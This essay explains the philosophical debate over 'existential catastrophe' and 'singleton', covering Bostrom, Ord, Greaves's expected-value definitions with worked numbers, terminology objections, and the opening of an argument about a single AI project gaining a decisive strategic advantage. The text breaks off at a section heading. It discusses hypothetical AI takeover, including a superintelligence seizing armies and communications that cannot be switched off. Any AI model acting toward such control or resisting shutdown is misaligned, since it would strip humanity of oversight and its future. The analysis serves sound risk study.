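# Existential catastrophe and the singleton in the debate over advanced AI

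## What do "existential catastrophe" and "singleton" mean, and where do the terms come from?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and is strong enough to stop any challenger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both terms their present meaning around 2000, and writers on advanced AI often use them together.

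Suppose an AI system gains control of the world's armies, factories and communications. Its goals do not require everyone's death, so it leaves a few million people alive, with enough food and medicine, on land it has no other use for. Nobody can switch it off or build a rival to it. Humanity has survived, perhaps in comfort, but the AI decides every large question about the future from then on. The word "singleton" describes who holds power in that world. Calling it an existential catastrophe adds a judgement about what humanity has lost, which a reader could reject while still agreeing that the world is a singleton.

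### Bostrom's 2002 definition

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) begins by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member of the group. An outcome is endurable if people can recover from it or at least find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Together, the two scales form a grid of six boxes, with examples in five and an X in the box for risks that are both global and terminal.

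| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk |

"Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. The sixth box, existential risk, covers what is terminal on a global scale. An existential risk is one that, if it came to pass, would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

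The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than *Homo sapiens*. Later writers usually say "humanity" for the same broad group, including descendants. If human beings one day gave way to successors they would have welcomed, that alone need not count as a loss.

Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes, called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. He took the names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. The definitions depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives because of technology. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life dies out. In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into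 posthumanity. A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but drifts slowly and irrevocably until the things people value have vanished or nearly vanished.

AI appears in more than one class. Bostrom's example of a bang is a superintelligent machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. His shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose its own idiosyncratic values. The scenario of the few million survivors fits best among the shrieks, but it could be classed as a crunch if the humans stay as they are and the AI does not itself count as a form of posthumanity.

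### The 2013 and 2020 wordings

Bostrom revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the new version as covering either "premature extinction" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" again refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. The word "premature" excludes the extinction of a species that has already achieved most of what it could. The word "desirable" adds to the definition a value judgement that the 2002 paper had made only in its descriptions of shrieks and whimpers.

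Bostrom also changed the classes, using technological maturity in place of posthumanity. A technologically mature civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain.

- Extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never gets there. Progress might, for instance, level off somewhat above where it stands today.
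- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

On this scheme the AI scenario is a flawed realisation, provided that technology in the AI's hands counts as humanity's own maturity.

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By potential he means all the futures still open to humanity, including achievements for which nobody has yet invented the means. He sorts catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but permanently terrible (unrecoverable dystopia). The AI scenario is of the third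 kind. Writers call the process that makes such a dystopia permanent "lock-in", which means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically impossible to change.

An unrecoverable dystopia does not have to look terrible to the people in it. Ord's examples include a world that permanently adopts one fundamentalist religion, and a world that deliberately replaces humans with machines incapable of feeling, not realising how much less valuable they are. An irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress would also count, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers immediately, but the choice may have made a catastrophic outcome unavoidable later in the child's life.

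Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. Convergence Analysis prefers to specify "the vast majority" of the potential in the definition, since readers could otherwise take "destruction" to mean total destruction. Each of these wordings has faults, and the disputes over them are largely about what "potential" means.

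### Risk, extinction and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that it happens. Careful authors still mix them up. Convergence Analysis cites a biosecurity paper in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a certain kind of pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues pointed out that this could mean a chance of causing extinction or a chance of creating a risk of extinction. The second reading makes little sense, they said, because any global pandemic carries at least some small risk of extinction.

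Bostrom calls the first atomic test, in 1945, the first man-made existential risk. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because, on his account, risk depends on the best estimate available when people have to decide. Ord also starts the dangerous era he calls the Precipice with that test, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

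Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and perhaps the most likely, but many writers use "existential" to mean extinction alone. This usage also appears in official documents. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a report from the research organisation RAND that responds to a 2022 act of the US Congress, reserve "existential risk" for human extinction and use "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Under these definitions, an AI takeover that spared a few million people would not count as existential. A government report and a philosophy paper may therefore use the word in different senses.

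"Global catastrophe" is a looser term. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed rough limits in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage does not qualify, one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses does, and the range between is vague. Most events above the upper limit would not destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Less obviously, an existential catastrophe can occur without being a global one. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online essay, gives the example of a dystopia that most people want. The world could gradually become one without any jump in deaths or economic damage, and perhaps nobody living there would recognise it as a catastrophe.

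### What a singleton is

In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. By 1998, Bostrom was using the word for a political condition. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message to an email list that September, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by physics and its own standards. He added that such a power could still permit savage competition inside its borders. Two months later, in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), he was "still looking for a really good definition". He was sure by then that a singleton did not have to be one mind, and thought the idea had more to do with whether a civilisation avoids waste on a global scale.

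The word "singleton" also appears in the appendix to the 2002 paper, which explains how evolution could lead to a whimper. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent resources on play or other unproductive pursuits would lose ground to those that did not. A society could subsidise the playful minds, but a rival society that saved the money would then outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a singleton, a world with one independent agent at the top.

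The fullest account of the singleton is a short note from 2005, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006). Bostrom attributes two powers to the agency at the top. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten, or an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it dominates the world. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. If enough agents follow a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it, and they can monitor compliance, self-interest may lead the rest to adopt it. Once everyone follows the code, and it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide,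 the code and its followers together count as the single agency. A singleton would also result if all advanced cultures converged on the same basic values.

"Singleton" is therefore a much broader term than "world government." A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. All the examples on Bostrom's list can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and this ability can serve good or terrible ends.

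### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis, as stated in 2005, is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. This is weaker than the "singleton thesis" of the 1998 message, which said that a *permanent* singleton would form "in the non-distant future". Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks it is more likely true than not, but he gives no numerical probability.

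One of his arguments is that a historical trend, if it continued, would end with humanity organised as a single unit. Human beings have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently into regional alliances and international bodies.

This extrapolation is weak. It rests on the history of one planet, and the last step differs in kind from the earlier ones. States grew partly because they had rivals to fight or trade with, and that pressure fades as the number of rivals falls. The most recent items on the list also lack the powers that define a singleton. The United Nations, for example, cannot tax anyone or redraw a border against the will of a major power. Meanwhile, the number of sovereign states has risen, as reflected in UN membership, which grew from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. The trend shows that large-scale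 coordination is possible, but it gives little reason to expect a singleton to result.

Bostrom also argued that better surveillance and reliable lie detection could make a singleton easier to build, though cryptography might make some centralised kinds harder. He thought that a single agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. This route to a singleton does not depend on the historical trend, since one project could become supreme in a world still full of nation states.

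### The vocabulary of AI takeover

An early definition in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997) describes a superintelligence as surpassing the best humans "in practically every way", including scientific creativity and social skills. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good had described how such a machine might arrive quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. People now call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

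A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology provides one depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a weapon that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. For example, an AI that could kill everyone only by destroying the machines it runs on would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

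In *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, Bostrom (2017) says that a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a position to form a singleton. Showing that it would form one requires a separate argument.

An AI takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain control of the world's future, with or without human consent. It need not produce a singleton, because several AI systems could take over and then hold one another in check. An outcome is multipolar if several powerful agents remain and none controls the rest.

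### Expected value and the ethics of future people

Arguments about existential risk usually compare policies by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of securing a future worth 1,000 units, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10 units, the same as a certain gain of 10. If the future could be enormously valuable, even a small reduction in the probability of losing it can outweigh large and certain benefits in the present.

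How valuable the future could be depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of wellbeing, so adding happy lives makes the world better. The loss from human extinction therefore includes all the wellbeing that future generations would have had. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot be worse off, so on these views extinction is bad chiefly for those alive when it happens.

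The choice between these views can change which events count as existential. Bostrom noticed that if "desirable" refers specially to people now alive, a smooth transition to a flourishing posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, unless life extension had a breakthrough or the dead were widely frozen for later revival. Almost everyone alive today would have died before that world arrived. He left the underlying question of value open.

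## What must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential?

An asteroid that kills everyone would be an existential catastrophe under any of the wordings that Bostrom and Ord have proposed. Those wordings give less help with a dictatorship that might one day fall. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sorts the possible definitions into four families, according to what an event has to take away:

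- intelligent life itself, through premature extinction;
- most of the value that the future would in fact have had;
- most of the future's expected value;
- most of humanity's potential.

Greaves, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, prefers the definition based on expected value. She also argues that "potential", when properly defined, amounts to the same thing, though she considers neither argument conclusive.

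### Premature extinction

Defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is too crude, partly because it omits Bostrom's word "premature". Humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down until it can't support life.

The term "human species" is also problematic. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that natural selection turns humans into a new species over millions of years. This species, *Gedanken experimentus*, is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than humans have ever been. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, yet the change looks desirable. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

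Greaves asks why the extinction of humans would matter more than that of other animals. She argues that humans have a greater capacity for wellbeing than members of most other species, and that their intelligence has let them build technologies that raise populations and living standards and might one day carry them beyond Earth. A different species could have both traits, so she replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life". Whether AI successors would have both traits is a separate dispute.

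The life must also have originated on Earth, though it need not still be there. An empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people had already moved to thriving settlements on other planets. But if life from Earth died out everywhere, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss. The resulting definition of an existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

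Defining existential catastrophe as extinction is clear, but it leaves out the collapses and dystopias that Bostrom and Ord meant to include. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence farming, with no advanced civilisation ever appearing again. Extreme climate change might permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can feed without making extinction more likely. The definition also leaves out an AI that takes over and spares some humans, whom *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares to the giant pandas that people have conserved.

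An extinction definition can also put the catastrophe at the wrong date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts, harvests fail for decades and everybody dies. Under an extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage came with the regime, after which it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. Ord's later estimates of the risk over the next hundred years follow the same reasoning. Convergence Analysis notes that he dates a slow disaster such as climate change by its point of no return, even if the worst effects arrive much later.

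### Value actually lost

Under a broader definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the difference between the future as it would otherwise go and a future in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. This measure includes good and bad effects on animals, since human survival changes them, but excludes the pleasures of aliens whom nobody ever meets, because they would be the same either way.

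Under this definition, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a dictatorship with powerful AI takes over the world and looks permanent. A week later, an observer could say that an existential catastrophe had very probably happened, but could not be certain. If the regime fell ten years later and civilisation recovered, there would have been no existential catastrophe. People could still talk sensibly about existential risk beforehand, because anything that made such a takeover less likely would also make a huge loss of value less likely.

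The trouble with the hindsight definition is that it can count a small act of kindness as an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay slightly alters the stranger's day, and then other people's, until different children are born than would otherwise have been. If one of their descendants founds a permanent world dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe under this definition.

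Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but is not sure that it is wrong. Accepting it would not commit anyone to foolish policies, such as spending money to discourage people from helping others cross the road. Nobody could have foreseen that the help would lead to a dictatorship, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to one by another route.

Requiring the loss to be part of the event itself would exclude the case, but it would also exclude almost every standard example. The deaths on Boxing Day 2004 are part of what people mean by the Boxing Day tsunami, whereas the dictatorship is only a distant effect of helping the stranger. But people who call a totalitarian takeover existential are thinking mainly of the ages that follow the coup, and most of the loss from extinction comes after the last death.

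Another way to fix the definition is to count a loss only if it follows from the event in a reasonably predictable way. This excludes the stranger's case, but it also makes the verdict depend on what people could have expected. Greaves suggests that it is then more natural to write expected value into the definition.

### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already taken that step in 2015. They define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Their motivating example is a regime that takes power and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent and drastic destruction of potential, does not clearly settle whether this takeover is existential. Denying that it is seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other existential catastrophe.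 But calling it existential becomes awkward if humanity does escape, since the loss then turns out not to have been permanent. Under the expected-value definition, the takeover counts because it makes good futures very improbable, even if humanity later escapes.

Greaves gives the idea a formula. Leaving out her notation for whose probabilities are in use, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

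EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

Here EV is the expected value of the future before C happens, and EV(C) is the expected value if C happens. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, so EV(X) is the expected value of whatever would be left without us. The left-hand side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the expected value lost if X happens, and α is the fraction of that loss that C must exceed to count as existential.

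Measuring against extinction fixes a problem with the 2015 wording. If the universe contains enough happy aliens, humanity's entire future might be a tiny fraction of all expected value, so under that wording even human extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe. The formula avoids this because the aliens' value appears in both terms of the bracket and cancels out.

Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the ordinary concept is just as vague. Convergence Analysis classes lasting losses that fall short of the threshold separately, as "non-existential trajectory changes", and warns that they can still be important.

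### A dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

The choice of α matters most when recovery is possible. Greaves considers a global dictatorship whose structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, with around a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. To illustrate how the definitions treat this case with invented numbers, let the future be worth 100 without the dictatorship, 0 if humanity goes extinct, 2 if it is spent entirely under the dictatorship, and 100 if people escape.

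With a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so the takeover has removed 97 per cent of the future's expected value. With a 30 per cent chance of escape, the expected value is 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 2 = 31.4, a loss of 69 per cent.

| What the takeover must remove | 1% chance of escape | 30% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| All intelligent, sentient life | Does not count | Does not count |
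| Most of the value that follows in fact | Counts unless people escape | Counts unless people escape |
| More than 50% of expected value | Counts (97% lost) | Counts (69% lost) |
| More than 90% of expected value | Counts (97% lost) | Does not count (69% lost) |
| Most of the value of the best future still possible | Does not count | Does not count |

On these figures, the takeover counts as existential at α = 0.5 as long as the chance of escape is below about 49 per cent, and at α = 0.9 as long as it is below about 8 per cent. Two people who accept the same formula and agree on every fact about a regime with a one in five chance of falling could still disagree about whether its arrival was existential if they choose different values of α.

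Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity enters such a regime and later loses its hope of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes, because the second event destroys most of the expected value that the first one left. This is true only if life under the dictatorship is worth very little compared with the chance of escape. If that chance was 30 per cent, losing it reduces the expected value from 31.4 to 2, a loss of 94 per cent. If it was 1 per cent, the expected value falls from 2.98 to 2, a loss of only a third, which is too small to count as a second existential catastrophe.

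At α = 0.9 in the 30 per cent case, the takeover removes 68.6 units and does not count as existential, while the later end of hope removes 29.4 units and does. This is because the formula compares each loss with the expected value just before it, and much less value remains by the time hope ends. "Existential" therefore does not rank events by the size of the damage, and the number of units lost is a better basis for choosing which of the two to prevent.

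### When extinction is not very bad

All of this measures catastrophes against extinction, which makes sense only if extinction is extremely bad, and some ethical views deny that it is. On a person-affecting view, people who never come into existence lose nothing. On a view that gives strong priority to reducing suffering, the suffering prevented by the end of humanity might matter more than the good that would be lost. Some writers also argue that humans harm other species so much that humanity's early end would increase total wellbeing.

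The formula starts to give implausible results when combined with these views. A simple person-affecting view might count only people now alive. The cost of extinction is then the value of the rest of their lives, and an event that ruined most of those lives would be existential even if their grandchildren recovered completely. The results are absurd if the future is worse than extinction. If the future has an expected value of −10, extinction has a value of 0 and α is 0.5, the right-hand side is −5. An event that changes nothing then counts as an existential catastrophe because its cost of 0 is greater than −5, while extinction does not count because its cost is −10.

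Greaves acknowledges that the events her definitions cover are sure to be very bad only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which she assumes. People who disagree would need another benchmark, and the right one would depend on their reasons. Those who object to humanity's treatment of animals, for example, could use a benchmark based only on the value of human lives. The concept would still be useful to them, because a permanent tyranny over billions of miserable people is terrible on nearly any view, including many on which extinction is not terrible.

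### What "potential" could mean

Most published definitions, including those of Bostrom and Ord, refer to potential. Ord deliberately left its exact meaning for later work, but mentioned two ways to define it. Potential could be the value of the best future still open to humanity, or the expected value of the future assuming humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves examines both, along with expected value without that assumption.

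The best-future reading has intuitive appeal, but it recognises too few losses of potential. It fits the thought that someone who stays at home on the night of a party may lose for ever the life they could have had with a person they would have met there. On a strict view of possibility, though, hardly any future ever becomes impossible. The two could still meet some other way, and Greaves points out that a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. The reading fails in the dictatorship case even without such far-fetched possibilities. The best future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, whether the chance of escape is 1 per cent or 30, so on this reading no potential has been lost. Ord cannot have wanted that result, since he says, in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, that a catastrophe can be existential even where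 "there remains some remote chance of recovery".

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar complaint. A totalitarian regime, or an AI system in control of the world, could bring about a wonderful future if it wanted to. That future is open to it in the sense that a person standing at a window is free to jump out, and it may be just as unlikely to choose it.

A defender might reply that only realistic possibilities count. Greaves answers that the line between realistic and unrealistic must then depend on probability, and that this leads back to expected value. Suppose, for example, that a future counts as realistic if its chance is at least 5 per cent. Raising the chance of escape from the dictatorship from 4 to 6 per cent then raises humanity's potential from 2 to 100, while the expected value rises only from 5.9 to 7.9. It is hard to believe that those two percentage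 points decide whether nearly everything or nothing has been lost.

Greaves also rejects the best-policy reading, though it fares better than the best-future reading. Many scenarios frighten people because nobody expects humanity to do what it should. The dictatorship might have a 90 per cent chance of falling if its subjects resisted together, but only a 1 per cent chance overall because fear and mistrust make joint resistance so unlikely. If they followed the best policy, the future would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2 = 90.2. On the best-policy reading, the takeover has therefore destroyed less than a tenth of humanity's potential, even though the future's expected value is 2.98.

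Her objection has less force against a regime whose subjects have no means of resisting, because the best they can do achieves very little. Humanity's potential then depends largely on whose choices count as humanity's. If the dictators' choices count, the best policy is for them to resign, and potential stays at 100 however secure the regime is. If only the subjects' choices count, it may fall almost to 2. A definition of potential that varies this much with whose choices are counted needs further work.

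That leaves expected value, and Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to use that term directly. The case for equating existential catastrophe with a loss of expected value works by elimination, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also observes that, on this definition, bad news could count as an existential catastrophe. If astronomers found that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might drop sharply, even though the universe itself had not changed. Greaves handles such cases by counting only the changes that an event would itself cause, which excludes this one because the discovery does not shrink the universe.

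The same paper points out that anyone who defines catastrophe this way has to estimate the future's current expected value. This problem is harder to avoid. Suppose there is a 98 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 2 and a 2 per cent chance of a free future worth 100. The expected value is 3.96. When the dictatorship arrives, the expected value falls to 2, a loss of just under half, so the takeover does not count as existential even at α = 0.5. Under this definition, the more certain people already were that a disaster would happen, the smaller the loss it counts as when it does. One answer is to measure the loss from an earlier date, when the disaster was less likely, but the definition does not specify how far back to go.

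### Existential eucatastrophe

An event might greatly increase the future's expected value instead of destroying most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe" and the chance of one "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe", which once meant any sudden turn. In Greaves's version, the gain must be at least comparable to the expected value the future already had.

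Overthrowing the dictatorship would easily count as a eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape was 1 per cent, success raises the expected value from 2.98 to 100, a gain of more than thirty times the earlier value. Even if the chance was 30 per cent, the gain is more than twice the earlier value. The history of that world would contain an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Historians could then say that preventing the takeover had been worth almost any sacrifice, given what people knew at the time, and also that it did far less harm in the end than anyone had reason to expect. Under the hindsight definition, they could say only that it did less harm than expected.

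Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe. The rise of multicellular organisms and of intelligence may have been others, to the extent that they were not bound to happen. They are candidates for what the economist Robin Hanson calls a great filter, a very improbable step on the way to an advanced civilisation. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and names the settlement of space as a possible future case.

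Cotton-Barratt (2015) asks in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?* whether people should deliberately aim for such gains. The suggestions include governments that take a longer view and a society in which it is normal to care about avoiding suffering. This is not obviously different from reducing existential risk. As Cotton-Barratt says, better government might be good for the future mainly because it would make later catastrophes less likely.

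Greaves offers a simple model of when raising existential hope and lowering existential risk coincide. For example, suppose the future is worth 100 if the great powers make a lasting peace, 10 if they do not, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If the odds of peace are even, the future's expected value is 55. Peace would add 45 and failure would remove 45, which is 82 per cent of the expected value, so a diplomat who improves the odds both raises existential hope and lowers existential risk. Now suppose that peace is already 99 per cent likely. The expected value is 99.1, failure would remove about 90 per cent of it, and success would add less than 1 per cent. There is still an existential risk but no longer an existential hope, because the good outcome is already expected.

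The two ideas also differ a little in ordinary language. If life never appears on a planet where it might have, we would more naturally call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years in which nothing happened.

### Objections to the terminology

Some critics accept that these outcomes matter but object to the terminology. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that an existential catastrophe need not have anything to do with existence. Civilisation might last until the end of the universe with much less welfare than it could have had. People living through a catastrophe need not notice it either. It would count as a catastrophe if people lived happily on Earth until the sun died and never spread to other stars. Arepo argues that a worldwide decision to stop valuing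 ever larger numbers of happy people would also count. Arepo favours an ethics that values larger numbers, but does not think terminology should settle the matter.

Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word "existential", but she replies that it calls for a better word and that the broader idea would need a definition under any name. The word could also be taken to refer to the existence of a flourishing future. As for bias, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever people care about and want in the world. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a contented civilisation that stays on Earth can therefore apply the definition with that judgement and conclude that no catastrophe has occurred.

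Torres had identified a problem with that reply seven years earlier. A transhumanist may think humanity reaches its potential by becoming posthuman, and an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres holds that no fact could settle their dispute. If each defines "existential catastrophe" by their own values, they will use the same term for opposite events. They would still agree that a lifeless Earth was a disaster, and they could at least see what they disagreed about.

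Torres also describes a Problem of Bad Extinction, in which scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. It copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent, kill every human being, then colonise the cosmos and flourish. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, and on a transhumanist view it has fulfilled its potential, so under Bostrom's definition there has been no existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively proposes to define the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". The massacre then counts as an existential catastrophe, but only if "we" excludes people who care about the copies. A supporter of the expected-value definition can also count it as one by giving weight to humanity's survival for its own sake. Someone who gives it no such weight can still call the killing monstrous, and deny only that it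 destroyed most of the future's value.

Arepo would also drop the word "unrecoverable". Arepo argues that the collapses and dystopias in Ord's and Bostrom's examples are harmful mainly because they keep humanity on Earth, where it goes extinct much sooner than it might have, and that whether a setback allows recovery is a matter of degree. On this view, even the 2008 financial crisis made extinction slightly more likely. Arepo concedes an exception for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its end. The example of the regime finally ended by a supervolcano also suggests why a separate word is useful, since people who want to prevent that loss need to act before the regime takes power rather than before the eruption. The point about degrees is sound, but a definition in which α marks off the largest losses on a continuous scale already allows for it.

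Another Forum post, *Existential risk is badly named*, objects on tactical grounds to grouping extinction with a levelling off of progress. Almost every ethical view gives people a reason to prevent extinction, but far fewer imply that it would be terrible if progress levelled off, since that judgement tends to rest on the value of creating as many happy minds as possible. By grouping the two, campaigners may weaken the case for preventing extinction for the many people who do not share that ethical view. The author later suggested separating extinction, collapse, plateauing and flawed realisation.

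Separating these outcomes is good practice, and supporters of the broad term already recommend some of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the broad term but treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as distinct endpoints, and asks anyone who describes a route to catastrophe to specify which one it leads to. However, it is doubtful that extinction always commands the wider agreement, because a person-affecting or suffering-focused view may give more reason to fear a permanent tyranny than a painless extinction.

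The last dispute is over the word "humanity". In the comments on Arepo's post, Fai asks why longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, write about "future people" when they mean all sentient beings. Pablo quotes Ord's explanation that he singles out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that the value of what they do includes its effects on animals. Fai replies that readers who miss this explanation, and perhaps some who see it, will still think mainly about humans, and compares the case to the replacement of "mankind" by "humanity". Pablo grants the point and suggests "future sentient beings", but finds no good substitute for "humanity's potential". Readers may take that phrase to mean the value humans could experience, while Ord means the value they could create.

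## Could one AI or one project get decisively ahead of all others?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could become strong enough to take over the world, and his answer depends mostly on timing. Projects racing towards the same technology tend to finish within a few years of one another, and a lead of that size has never let anyone take over the world. Bostrom thinks it might be enough with AI, because the leading system could improve enormously before the next one caught up.

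### The argument from lead and takeoff speed

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the first project would probably finish before anyone else had started. A slow takeoff would leave time for many projects to catch up, and a moderate one could have either result.

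The argument has four steps:

1. One project starts its takeoff at least a few months before the next.
2. During those months, its AI becomes many times more capable.
3. Rivals do not close the gap by copying, stealing or joining forces.
4. A project far enough ahead of everyone else has a decisive strategic advantage.

The first step is the easiest to support. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that the leaders in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the American project.

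The second step is a matter of compound growth. If the leader is ahead by a time L, and capability doubles in every period D, then the leader is more capable than the runner-up by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table applies this to a lead of six months.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability as a multiple of the runner-up's |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Month | 6 | 64 |
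| Week | 26 | About 67 million |

The same six-month lead is modest in the first row and overwhelming in the last. It can be overwhelming even if the runner-up has begun its own takeoff. Suppose that a superintelligence is about 1,000 times as capable as the system that began the takeoff, and that capability doubles monthly. The leader reaches superintelligence in ten months. By then the runner-up has been taking off for four months and has reached only 16 times the starting level. Bostrom allows for overlapping takeoffs like this, and the gap is wider if the doublings come faster as the AI improves.

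The runner-up reaches any given level six months after the leader does. If progress stops at 1,000 times the starting level, the two projects are equal again in month sixteen. In this calculation, the leader's superiority is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it to keep the runner-up from catching up.

### What the calculation leaves out

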